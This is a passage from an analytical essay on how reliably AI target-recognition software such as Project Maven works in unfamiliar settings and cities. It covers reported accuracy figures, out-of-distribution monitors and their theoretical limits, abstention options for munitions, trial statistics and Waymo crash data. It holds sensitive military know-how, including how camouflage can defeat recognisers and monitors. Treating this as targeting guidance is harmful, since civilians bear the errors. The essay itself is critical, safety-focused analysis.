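Project Maven, the American system that some staff had expected to catch the outdated record in Minab, began in 2017 as an effort to find objects in drone video. Its models later worked on satellite images too. People check the results, so Maven is AI-assisted. Its reported scores are useful because the software searches for military objects from above, as an armed drone would.

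Many of the public details come from one reporter, Katrina Manson of Bloomberg, whose book on the project appeared in 2026. She described its findings to The Wire China, a news site, and in Bateman and Manson's podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026). Two reviews, Kraus's *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026) and the unsigned *Point, click, destroy* (2026), add figures from the book. York's *NYT* (2024), an article for the Kyiv Independent, repeats earlier figures from Bloomberg. Where these accounts agree, they don't independently confirm one another.

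| Place or condition | Reported result | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Somalia, early use | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Afghanistan | 70% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% accuracy or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, before retraining | Detection scores of 10–30% | The Wire China |
| Tanks in various kinds of image | About 60%, against 84% for soldiers | York |
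| Tanks in snow | 30% | York |

The figures may measure different things, so they don't form one series. The figure for Somalia measures precision, since it counts wrong detections. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, the first model identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80 per cent accuracy a week after combat trials began. Both figures could be correct if that accuracy is recall. A model that finds 80 of 100 objects and also raises 100 false alarms has a recall of 80 per cent, but 56 per cent of its detections are wrong.

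Maven's accuracy was 40 points lower in the Philippines than in Afghanistan, which is the closest the program comes to a comparison between familiar and unfamiliar places. *Point, click, destroy* attributes the drop to a change in the background behind the people in view, from dusty yellow ground to thick green jungle. Manson told The Wire China that the objects were also different. Nobody has published the score of a model trained in the Philippines, so some of the drop could reflect how hard it is to find anyone in a jungle.

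In Ukraine, both the landscape and the targets changed. Maven's models made errors in snow. They also failed to recognise tanks and couldn't distinguish a working tank from one whose turret had been blown off, so analysts couldn't use them to tell whether a strike had succeeded. An autonomous weapon with the same fault might attack a wreck, possibly after civilians had gathered around it.

By York's figures, Maven identified 60 per cent of tanks in general and 30 per cent in snow, while soldiers identified 84 per cent in general. York gives no separate score for soldiers in snow, so the figures don't show whether snow affected the software more than it affected people. He also doesn't say how many tanks were in the test. If the snow test used 50 tanks, a score of 30 per cent would be compatible with a true rate of about 17 to 43 per cent, or about 27 to 33 per cent if it used 1,000.

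Software with a recall of 30 per cent would miss most of the enemy's tanks, but false detections are more worrying for bystanders. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it arrived in Ukraine. At that rate, one complete search of a city of 100 square kilometres would produce 1,000 false detections. If the software also found 50 real military vehicles, about 95 per cent of its alarms would be wrong. The review gives no number for correct detections, and the rate over a city might be higher or lower than the average for Ukraine.

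An analyst with a satellite image can zoom in, compare it with last week's picture and discard a false detection before anyone acts on it. Maven's figures are therefore some evidence of how well the software recognizes objects from above, but they don't measure the harm the same software would cause if it chose targets alone.

The software was sometimes useful despite its poor average scores. Kraus recounts a live raid in which a model detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the people watching had noticed. In another case, an analyst took 40 seconds to spot a shepherd who had walked into view just before a strike, while Maven took less than a second on the same video. These are single episodes that supporters would naturally remember, and *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia.

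### Retraining on new images

After the models failed in Ukraine, the Maven team collected more satellite images, including pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and asked the companies that had built the models to retrain them. Detection scores began to recover, though Manson did not tell The Wire China by how much. In the podcast she said that companies retrained models overnight, but the whole process took longer. By May 2022, about three months after the invasion began, American soldiers were frequently passing the locations of possible targets to Ukraine with Maven's help, according to Kraus. The models' poor recognition was not the only cause of the delay.

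Retraining can be slow even on a fast computer, partly because the images have to be labelled. According to *Point, click, destroy*, one algorithm needs around 10,000 accurately labelled images. At a minute per image, that takes about 167 hours, or a little over a day for 20 people on eight-hour shifts. The Maven team first tried military volunteers, but their labelling was inconsistent, and some grew so frustrated that they scrawled swear words on the pictures. The American agency that now oversees part of the project has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

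New images can also be unrepresentative, as the Avengers team's early road-camera footage was. A model retrained mostly on images of tank columns on a main road could lose accuracy when the tanks disperse into villages and woods.

Ukrainian developers train on their own drone footage, so they can add a new vehicle or a new kind of camouflage to their training data soon after it appears. A small model that covers a few classes also takes less computing power to retrain than a large general one. Retraining helps less in a city that the fighting has only just reached.

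Of the studies here, the experiments with German scans best measure how much local examples help. Wang and colleagues found that a detector trained on Lyft's or Waymo's data needed only 20 labelled German scenes to match one trained from scratch on 500. The detector had already learned what cars look like in general, and the local scenes mainly corrected details. Earlier training should help less with objects missing from the original data. Twenty street scenes from a city without tanks, for example, would not show a model what tanks look like there.

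### Synthetic images and pretrained models

Wang and colleagues created a simple form of synthetic data by changing only the size of the cars in real German scans. This raised the score on Waymo's data by 41 points without any labelled American scenes, but someone had to know, or guess correctly, that vehicle size was the problem. An army could do the equivalent before the first battle by adding snow or dust to existing pictures, or by removing turrets from the vehicles in them.

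A model that performs well in artificial rain may still fail in real rain. Taori and others, cited by Diet and colleagues, found little or no correlation between models' performance under artificial changes and their performance under natural ones. Training on synthetic pictures may still help, but developers need real pictures from the new conditions to find out whether it did.

Pretraining means training a model on a large, general collection before engineers adapt it to a narrower task. The comparison of 20 German scenes with 500 is a small-scale example, since it used one driving dataset to prepare a model for another. Larger models pretrained on huge collections of internet pictures have probably processed many images of snow, jungle and wrecked vehicles, so fewer scenes should be entirely new to them. Their training data may still include few pictures of a particular army's trucks from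 60° above. A model that runs well in a data centre may also be too large or slow for the computer on a small drone.

A network's design matters as well as its training data. Diet and colleagues found that ConvNeXt-Tiny, the newest of their three networks, held up better than the other two under every kind of change they tested. It also scored highest on ImageNet's ordinary photographs, with 81.3 per cent against 77.1 and 74.9. Three networks are too few to establish that those which do better on ordinary photographs also hold up better under change.

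### Whether newer models do better

The scores above with a date are for models from 2024 or earlier, several of them from 2022 or before. They are evidence that large losses have happened, but they are not estimates for a recogniser built in 2026. Accounts of more recent military work are less precise, but they don't suggest that the problem has disappeared.

The clearest recent case is the Maven team's work on recognising Chinese vessels at sea. The team began a large effort to collect pictures of them in 2023 and, according to *Point, click, destroy*, gathered hundreds of thousands of inputs from ships, ports, buoys and infrared sensors. In 2025 it showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officer, that a model could recognise a Chinese destroyer. But Manson told The Wire China that accuracy is still lower than anyone would want. On a boat with one camera,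 a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking. The sea has few kinds of object, so if these problems remain there despite so much data, a larger training set alone is unlikely to solve them in a city.

The team also tried to move Maven's models from satellite images to drones. Manson said in the podcast that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on the drones she investigated. Unfamiliar views were only part of the trouble. The models also arrived late, each type of drone needed its own software connections, and some companies preferred their own models. The setback therefore doesn't measure how much accuracy a recogniser loses when it switches to a different sensor.

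The US Army is training another recogniser on images from a range of environments so that it can find camouflaged or partly hidden targets. ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* describes trials with an operational unit and a planned flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Training on varied images should help, but a good result at Yuma would mainly show how well the recogniser works in a desert. To show that newer models have narrowed the gap, the army would have to test an old and a new model in the same unfamiliar places and publish the precision and recall of both.

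### The effect of a city itself

None of these experiments separates the effect of a city from the effect of any new place. Wang and colleagues changed the country, the vehicles and the sensor together. Maven's published scores compare a desert with a jungle or with snow, and none is specific to a city. The lowest scores, in the Philippines and Ukraine, came with changes of background, season and target that could also occur in open country. The results are good evidence that perception models make more errors on unfamiliar inputs, but they don't show that cities produce more of those errors than other places.

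An experiment on that question would need at least four test sites: a city and some farmland in the region that supplied the training data, and a city and some farmland elsewhere. The drone, the season, the flying height and the types of vehicle would have to be the same at all four. Suppose the recogniser finds these shares of the vehicles:

| | Farmland | City |
|---|---|---|
| Training region | 85% | 80% |
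| New region | 75% | 55% |

In this invented example, the recogniser is 5 percentage points less accurate in the city than on farmland within the training region, which could be due to clutter and occlusion. Moving to a new region lowers accuracy by 10 points on farmland and 25 in the city. Neither urban clutter nor the new region by itself explains the extra 15-point loss in the city. If the move had lowered accuracy by 10 points in both settings, cities would be harder for the recogniser, but it would generalise to new cities as well as to new farmland. One pair of cities would not be enough to show this effect, because the second city could be unusually different from the first.

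The same table would also need to list false alarms per square kilometre, because recall doesn't measure how many civilian vehicles the software marks as military. Armed forces may accept different rates in different places. Manson reports that American planners expect to tolerate more recognition errors in a Pacific sea war than on land, especially in a city, because commercial ships could have time to leave a declared war zone. City residents often can't leave, so a recogniser whose error rate is acceptable at sea could be too dangerous to use in a city.

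## Whether a system can recognise an unfamiliar input

Errors on unfamiliar scenes would harm far fewer bystanders if a weapon could recognise such scenes and hold fire. Engineers try to do this with a runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether the weapon can rely on its perception model's output. If the check fails, the system abstains, meaning it declines to act. Networks rarely abstain unaided. Corbière (2022), in *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, notes that they tend to give over-confident answers in unfamiliar situations, when they should abstain.

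A good monitor is much simpler than the system it checks, so it seldom fails. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that stops when a laser detects an obstacle within its braking distance. No comparable rule exists for telling a folded crane from a gun, so monitors for perception models must rely on indirect signs.

### Four kinds of monitor

The most common sign is the model's own confidence. For an input *x*, the monitor takes the highest of the softmax fractions and compares it with a threshold *t*:

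*s*(*x*) = maxᵢ *p*(label *i* | *x*)

accept the label if *s*(*x*) ≥ *t*; abstain if *s*(*x*) < *t*

With *t* at 0.9, the truck that scored 0.93 for "military" passes, and a vehicle that scores 0.7 and 0.3 does not. Engineers often choose *t* so that 95 per cent of familiar test pictures pass. As the softmax example showed, an input that fits every class poorly can still pass. A monitor that used the highest raw score instead would catch some of these inputs. Corbière trained a second network to estimate the probability that the first one gives to the correct label.

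Other monitors measure distance from the training examples. Before a network labels a picture, it turns the picture into a list of numbers called features. The monitor stores the average features of each class and their usual spread, then measures how far a new input is from the nearest average. If trucks average 10 on some feature with a standard deviation of 2, an input at 16 is three standard deviations away and might trigger an alarm. The standard measure, the Mahalanobis distance, combines all the features and accounts for those that rise and fall together.

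A cruder monitor compares the images directly. Sikar and Garcez counted how many pixels had each level of brightness in frames from a simulated road. The counts for two ordinary frames overlapped by about 80 per cent, but making every pixel in one frame 120 levels brighter reduced the overlap to about 10 per cent. This method works for glare or darkness, but it would miss a crane painted in a truck's colours because the counts don't record where the pixels are.

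Engineers can also train several networks from different random starting points and raise an alarm when they disagree. If three networks give scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30 for "military", the disagreement is a warning, even though either of the first two scores would have passed on its own. But the networks were all trained on the same examples, so they may all make the same mistake.

Finally, a monitor can check one sensor against another. If the system labels an object in the camera image "truck", but the laser rangefinder and the object's size in the picture imply that it is 2 metres long, it may be a toy or a painted sign. A thermal camera can show that a supposed tank has a cold engine. Such checks catch broken sensors and simple decoys, but Ferreira and colleagues point out that a backup sensor does not help with a known kind of object in an unusual form, such as an overturned truck.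 The checks would also miss an unfamiliar mobile crane, because every sensor's reading would be consistent with a large, heavy, warm vehicle. Many small drones carry only one camera, so they cannot make these checks.

### Missed inputs and needless stops

Every threshold for flagging unfamiliar inputs produces two kinds of error, missed detections and false alarms. Suppose a weapon processes 10,000 inputs, of which 200 are unfamiliar, and its monitor catches 90 per cent of those while raising false alarms on 5 per cent of the rest. The monitor would miss 20 unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flag 490 familiar ones.

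| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 200 unfamiliar inputs | 180 | 20 |
| 9,800 familiar inputs | 490 | 9,310 |

The monitor misses 20 unfamiliar inputs and stops the system needlessly 490 times, so only 27 per cent of its alarms are correct. It is still useful, because the share of unfamiliar inputs among the inputs it lets through falls from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent. A stricter threshold would catch some of the 20 it misses but would also cause more needless stops.

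A monitor that catches most unfamiliar inputs can still miss most wrong labels. If the recogniser mislabels half of the unfamiliar inputs and 5 per cent of the familiar ones, it makes 100 mistakes on unfamiliar inputs and 490 on familiar ones. The monitor stops 90 of the 100. If its false alarms are unrelated to the recogniser's mistakes, it stops only about 25 of the 490, so roughly 475 of the 590 wrong labels get through. A confidence monitor should do better, because networks are often less confident when they are wrong. Ferreira and colleagues recommend judging monitors by how many wrong labels they catch.

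In video at 30 frames a second, a 5 per cent false-alarm rate means an average of 1.5 false alarms every second. Designers can require an alarm to last for several frames, but this also delays real alarms.

### Results on road scenes in 2025 and 2026

Most of the public tests use photographs taken from cars. The monitor gives every pixel an anomaly score, so that it can mark the unfamiliar part of a picture. The models usually learn the 19 classes of Cityscapes, and the test pictures contain something else. One such test, Fishyscapes, has a part called Lost & Found, which consists of real photographs with unexpected objects on the road. *OoDDINO* (2025) gives these scores for it:

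| Method | Average precision | Familiar pixels wrongly flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 40.34 | 10.36% | 90.82 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 56.57 | 11.24% | 96.75 |
| RPL, a method from 2023 | 70.61 | 2.52% | 99.39 |
| OoDDINO | 93.12 | 0.06% | 99.42 |

The third column is measured with the threshold set to catch 95 per cent of the unfamiliar pixels. AUROC is the chance that a random unfamiliar pixel gets a higher anomaly score than a random familiar one, so 50 is no better than guessing. AUROC can be misleadingly high when unfamiliar pixels are rare. For example, softmax confidence has an AUROC of almost 91 but an average precision of only 40.

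Results from 2026 are also strong, though the test sets differ too much to rank the methods. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) raised average precision on the Lost & Found validation images from 46.0 to 69.5. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reached 92.83 on the anomaly track of the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark. It also wrongly flagged 2.89 per cent of familiar pixels, which could amount to a patch of 170 by 170 pixels in a million-pixel image.

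These benchmarks are small and fairly easy. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) has 100 test images in its anomaly track, and its numerical experiments leave out one subset of pictures because they differ too much from the rest. A monitor that made no mistakes on 100 independent pictures could still fail on up to about 3 per cent of similar ones. The objects in that track also tend to stand out more than a rocket launcher that someone has tried to hide.

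The newest method shows how much a monitor can depend on its setting. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results so far on SegmentMeIfYouCan's obstacle track. Two large pretrained networks supply the features, and further models estimate how probable those features are for each known class. A third pretrained network then divides the picture into objects. To reduce false alarms, the software gives the lowest anomaly score in the picture to everything that matches "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" or "sky". That is sensible for a car, which should not brake for a drawing on the asphalt. A weapon that used the same rule could never raise an alarm about a person whom the software had mistaken for part of a bush. Delić and colleagues say that the list would have to change for uses other than driving. Safety engineers would also prefer a much simpler component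 than one that needs three large networks.

Overhead pictures have received less attention. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) includes satellite images in its tests, along with medical and farming pictures. It argues on theoretical grounds that a network trained with labels on a single type of picture discards whatever those pictures all share, because the shared information doesn't help it choose between labels. A network trained to sort vehicles in summer footage, for example, would not need to encode the season, so a monitor that uses its features may fail to react to snow. The paper proposes taking the features from a model that has kept this information. None of the tests described here used drone video of a city at war.

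### What theory rules out

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether any training method could guarantee a good monitor. They call detection learnable if some method, trained only on familiar examples, gets arbitrarily close to the best possible monitor as the number of examples grows. The same method must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration.

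If every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs is allowed, no method can recognise the unfamiliar ones in all of them. The proof uses cases where the same picture can come from either group. Suppose the training set contains the builders' white pickups but none that the garrison has seized. If the garrison drives 10 per cent of the pickups that a weapon meets, the monitor with the fewest errors accepts them all. If the garrison drives 90 per cent, the best monitor rejects them all. The training set is the same in both cases, so any method produces the same monitor for both, and that monitor is badly wrong in at least one.

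Fang and colleagues prove that, under some mild conditions on the type of monitor, detection can still be unlearnable when no picture belongs to both the familiar and the unfamiliar group. Roughly speaking, unfamiliar inputs may lie arbitrarily close to familiar ones, and familiar examples alone don't show where the boundary between them is. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), they extended the impossibility results to AUROC, a performance measure that doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are.

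The same work also shows that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. With a standard type of neural network and no overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures technically meet that condition, but even a grey picture of 10 by 10 pixels has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible versions, so the result is little help to a developer with a few million photographs. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

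*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) is more hopeful. If engineers know that every unfamiliar input lies more than some distance τ from every familiar one, the monitor can accept inputs within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It then never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects familiar ones less often as the training set grows. Engineers generally cannot know in advance how many examples will be enough, but there is an upper limit if the familiar inputs all fit within a region of known size. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may work because real data often have a helpful property of this kind.

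That property may not hold in a city at war. A bulldozer and a tank may be far apart in a network's features, but an army that hides rockets in a bread van is trying to make it indistinguishable from an ordinary bread van. Ferreira and colleagues expect that inputs an opponent designs to cause errors will also get past general-purpose monitors. Even without an opponent, the engineers would have to know τ for objects they have never photographed.

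### The criticism that monitors measure the wrong thing

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that neither confidence scores nor distance scores measure the probability that an input came from a different distribution. A confidence score measures how sure a model is about which known label fits best, and a distance score measures whether an input produces unusual features. A network trained to tell trucks from cars may confidently label a dog "truck" if the dog has the features it uses to identify trucks.

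They trained a network to label pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95 per cent accuracy, and then gave it pictures of dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', because the network had never been trained to separate the two, and the distance monitor's AUROC was 53.7. They also tested 14 image models on several sets of unfamiliar photographs. Confidence monitors set to accept 95 per cent of familiar pictures missed, on average, over 60 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. In the example of 10,000 inputs, that miss rate would leave the needless stops at 490 but raise the number of missed inputs from 20 to more than 120.

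The usual remedies helped less than one might hope:

- Adding an "anything else" class works only for things that resemble the examples in it. After training with cups and skyscrapers in that class, a network recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but failed on hamsters and mice.
- Training a network to be unsure about a large set of outside pictures improved detection on most tests. It also cut accuracy by more than 10 per cent on altered pictures of the known classes, which is a poor bargain for a camera that has to work through dust.
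- Networks trained on more data become more certain and disagree less, even about unfamiliar inputs. Disagreement can therefore become a worse warning sign as the training set grows.
- Bigger models trained on internet pictures did better. In the hardest test, though, familiar and unfamiliar pictures still overlapped in the largest model's features, leaving an error of over 5 per cent that no distance score could remove.

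The best evidence that monitors do measure something relevant comes from road scenes. On Lost & Found, average precision is more than twice as high with OoDDINO as with softmax confidence. Some poor results also come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), which broadly supports Li and colleagues, traced one AUROC of 32.6 to a benchmark that had counted a training class as unfamiliar. Correcting the mistake raised the score to 91.1. Li and colleagues accept that training on many classes generally helps.

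The two sides disagree less than they seem to. High benchmark scores are evidence that a monitor can catch many unfamiliar objects of the kinds in the benchmark, but they don't establish how it will do with other kinds. The hamster and bottle examples suggest that the difference can be large. Users therefore can't rely on a monitor in a city until somebody has tested it there on objects its designers didn't choose. The argument about cities doesn't require the stronger claim that monitors don't work.

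### A familiar street with people behind a wall

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would do nothing about partial observability. A common type of military truck might be parked beside an ordinary block of flats at noon, with a family behind the wall. The picture closely resembles thousands in the training set, and the label "military truck" is correct. Confidence is high, the features are close to the average, several networks give the same label, and the thermal camera shows a warm engine, so no check flags the image even though the family is hidden from view.

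A monitor computes its score from the sensor reading. If the street with the family and the street without the family produce the same reading, they get the same score, and no threshold can separate them. The monitor might therefore pass all 845 trucks where the sensor detected nobody in the earlier example, including the 180 that had people nearby.

Better training data can make a system less likely to flag scenes where people are hidden from view. A system trained in open country might flag a row of tall façades as unfamiliar. Once its developers add city footage, it stops flagging them, even though the walls hide as many people as before.

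Software that keeps track of the places the drone's sensors have not covered would help. From the drone's position and a model of the buildings, it can calculate which parts of the danger area are in view and mark the rest as unknown instead of empty. It then needs an estimate of how many people such places usually contain. Suppose a warhead endangers everyone within 20 metres, an area of about 1,260 square metres, and walls or roofs hide 40 per cent of it. If hidden space in that district holds one person per 100 square metres, the expected number of people out of sight is about five. If they were scattered independently, the chance that nobody was there would be below 1 per cent. People gather in rooms, so the true chance is higher, but still far too low to permit a strike under the 4.8 per cent limit used earlier. Meeting that limit would require a density of about one person per 10,000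 square metres.

This calculation can produce a warning even when the image looks ordinary. It needs a current model of the buildings and a fair estimate of who is inside them, and both go out of date in a war. It would also rule out a large share of strikes in any inhabited district, unless the weapon had a much smaller warhead or could first observe from several sides.

### What holding fire means for a munition in flight

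Sikar and Garcez argue that an autonomous system should stop or hand control to a person when conditions shift beyond a tested limit. Stopping is usually safe for a car, though stalled driverless taxis have sometimes blocked roads. A munition in the air can't stop, and its options depend on how it flies.

A loitering drone with battery to spare has the best options if it abstains from attacking. It can circle, look from another side or fly home. A one-way drone near the end of its battery has to come down somewhere with its explosive on board. It could disarm the warhead and crash, or head for an empty place that its operators chose before launch. In a city there may be no such place within reach, and a field that was empty last week may now hold tents. A fast missile in its final second may be able to steer aside, but only towards whatever is next to the target. A mine abstains by not exploding,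 but it stays armed in the ground, where the next person may set it off.

Time also limits the choice. At 100 km/h, a drone covers its last 100 metres in 3.6 seconds. If an operator needs five seconds to study the picture and decide, the system has to raise the alarm at least 140 metres from the target, where recognisers tend to be less accurate.

Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers decide before deployment how a system will respond to each alarm. For a weapon, that means choosing the abort action along with the threshold. The action should work without a better label, since Ferreira and colleagues warn that a system may not get one for a new kind of object.

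### Who bears the cost, and what happens without a link

Holding fire can also get people killed. A rocket launcher that a drone doesn't strike may fire on a town an hour later, and a tank left alone may kill the soldiers who asked for the strike. If a defensive gun abstains when a missile approaches a crowded ship, the missile hits the ship. Abstaining is therefore the safe choice only where striking the wrong target would be worse than failing to strike a real one. That will often be true in a city full of civilians, but a commander and a resident may well weigh the two errors differently.

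The commander sets the threshold. Needless stops leave his own side with lost drones and surviving targets, while missed alarms harm the people under the drone, who have no say in the setting. Suppose an army loosens the threshold in the example until false alarms fall from 5 to 1 per cent and the monitor catches only 60 per cent of unfamiliar inputs. Needless stops drop from 490 to 98, which its soldiers would welcome, but missed inputs rise from 20 to 80. An opponent may also give the army reason to loosen the threshold. If odd paint or scrap on a tank's roof makes drones turn away, crews will soon use it, and the army whose drones keep turning away will be tempted to switch the monitor off.

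Abstention is much less of a drawback when the drone has a working radio link, because it can pass doubtful cases to its operator. The operator may recognise a crane that the software has no label for, or ask a colleague what stands on that street. In the first version of the example, the operator would have to review 670 alarms, 490 of them false, which is manageable over several days but hardly in an hour.

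If the link fails, the weapon has to follow a rule someone wrote in advance. If buildings blocked the signal and the battery allows, it can climb until the signal returns. Otherwise it either holds fire or continues. If drones always held fire when the link was down, the enemy could stop them all with one jammer. Ukraine's last-stage guidance avoids this problem. A compromise would let a weapon finish an attack on a target that a person has confirmed, but forbid it to choose a new target alone after the monitor raises an alarm. This rule would still fail to protect a family hidden behind a wall, because the monitor would never raise an alarm for them.

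## What tests can show, and the comparison with driverless taxis

If an army can't rely on a monitor to stop a weapon's mistakes, it needs to know how often the weapon makes them. The usual way to find out is to run trials and count the failures. Reliability is the probability that a system does what its users intend, for a stated period and under stated conditions. For a weapon that will operate over a city, those conditions are the hardest thing to reproduce in a trial.

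### What a clean run of trials establishes

Suppose an army sends a drone at targets on a test range 300 times, and it never attacks the wrong object. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the drone fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians look for the failure rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

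(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate is 1 per cent. A drone that picks the wrong target once in 100 attacks would still get through 300 trials without a mistake about one time in 20.

Establishing a low failure rate takes many trials. To show that the rate is at most one in 1,000, the army needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, or 300 days at ten flights a day. A single failure in *n* trials raises the upper limit on the rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the army would then need roughly 470 trials to claim a limit of 1 per cent. In the earlier example of a street where one vehicle in 1,000 was military, the recogniser needed a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000. To establish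 that rate, testers would have to show it 300,000 different civilian vehicles without a false alarm.

The trials also have to be independent. Repeats under the same conditions add little, as with video frames. If an army runs 30 trials on each of ten days, and the weather alone decides whether the drone works, the army has only ten independent results, and the upper limit is 26 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

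### Why a score from a test range says little about a city

The 3/*n* rule applies only to conditions like those of the trials. In the invented example below, a drone has the same failure rate for each kind of scene in both places, and the only difference is how often it meets each kind.

| Kind of scene | Failure rate | Share of scenes on the range | Share of scenes in the city |
|---|---|---|---|
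| Familiar and in clear view | 0.1% | 98% | 60% |
| Partly hidden | 5% | 2% | 30% |
| Unfamiliar object | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| **Overall failure rate** | | **0.2%** | **3.6%** |

The drone has a 55 per cent chance of completing 300 trials on the range without a failure. If it does, the army would put the upper limit on its failure rate at 1 per cent, although the true rate in the city is more than three times that. More trials on the same range would lower the limit and increase the error, because none of them would include an unfamiliar object.

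Testing each kind of scene separately makes the exact mix in the city matter much less, because 300 clean trials of each kind put the limit at 1 per cent for every kind. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) recommend breaking accuracy down in this way and comparing the validation data with data from the place where the system will work. But testers can only include the kinds of scene they have thought of. Larwood and colleagues describe how to validate the range of conditions that a system's designers have specified as an open research question.

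An army could also test the weapon in several cities that supplied none of its training data. The number of cities limits what the army can conclude about the next one, however many flights it makes in each. If the weapon passes in all five cities tested, it could still fail in up to 45 per cent of similar cities, according to the exact formula.

### Driverless taxis as a counter-example

Driverless taxis are the strongest evidence against the claim that software can't model a city. They drive among pedestrians, cyclists, parked vans and buildings that block the view. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has more than 4,000 of them in 15 American cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco,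 Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes these crash rates per million miles:

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The driverless taxis had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, while human drivers would have had about 93 over the same distance. The totals include crashes that other people caused.

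The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on non-freeway roads in the same counties. Waymo takes their crashes from police records and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human injury crash figure, because people fail to report an estimated 32 per cent of these crashes. Without that correction, Waymo's cars would still have about 74 per cent fewer injury crashes than the human drivers.

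Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers, the latest based on 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that at that point the cars had 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes. The 2026 totals are the company's own update.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body of American car insurers, independently compared driverless cars with human drivers for 2021 to 2024. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read each of the companies' crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. This excluded trivial events, such as a car scraping its underside entering a car park. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. The study is a preprint and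 relies on 64 crashes.

The two studies differ on whether a denser city is harder. In Waymo's figures, human drivers have 3.4 times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while Waymo's cars have only 1.2 times as many. By that measure, the software handles a dense city better than people do. But IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the overall reduction in crashes relative to human drivers at 76 per cent in Phoenix and only 35 per cent in San Francisco. Part of the difference may arise because the IIHS study compared Waymo with drivers across each whole urban area, which would make Waymo look worse if its cars spent most of their time in the busiest districts. The two studies also counted different kinds of crash.

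### Criticisms of the figures

*Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (Infobae, 2026) cites critics who say that Waymo compares new cars full of costly sensors with a human fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. They argue that the results mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. A comparison with attentive drivers in new cars would probably narrow the gap, but Waymo's cars would still have about one injury crash every 1.5 million miles, which is good evidence that they model their streets well.

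The cars also often travel empty, so fewer people are on board to get hurt (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Infobae that dashboards that show averages can serve as publicity that plays down rare cases, embarrassing traffic jams and minor incidents.

The evidence is also weakest for rare outcomes. Three of Waymo's areas have had no crash with a serious injury or death, but the 3/*n* rule applies to miles as well as trials, so after *n* miles without such a crash, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* per mile.

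| Area | Driverless miles | Upper limit per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles, the driverless taxis are very probably safer than human drivers by this measure. In Atlanta, they had no crashes of this kind over 8.6 million miles, but their true rate could still be higher than the human rate. Clubic reports that even the combined mileage is too small to assess fatal crashes separately.

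### Failures in unusual conditions

Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, describes several failures in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI* (2026), a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. The most serious happened in San Francisco in late 2023. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian at night and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a competitor of Waymo. The Cruise car detected her and braked hard but still hit her, and she ended up underneath it. It then drove to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She spent almost a year in hospital.

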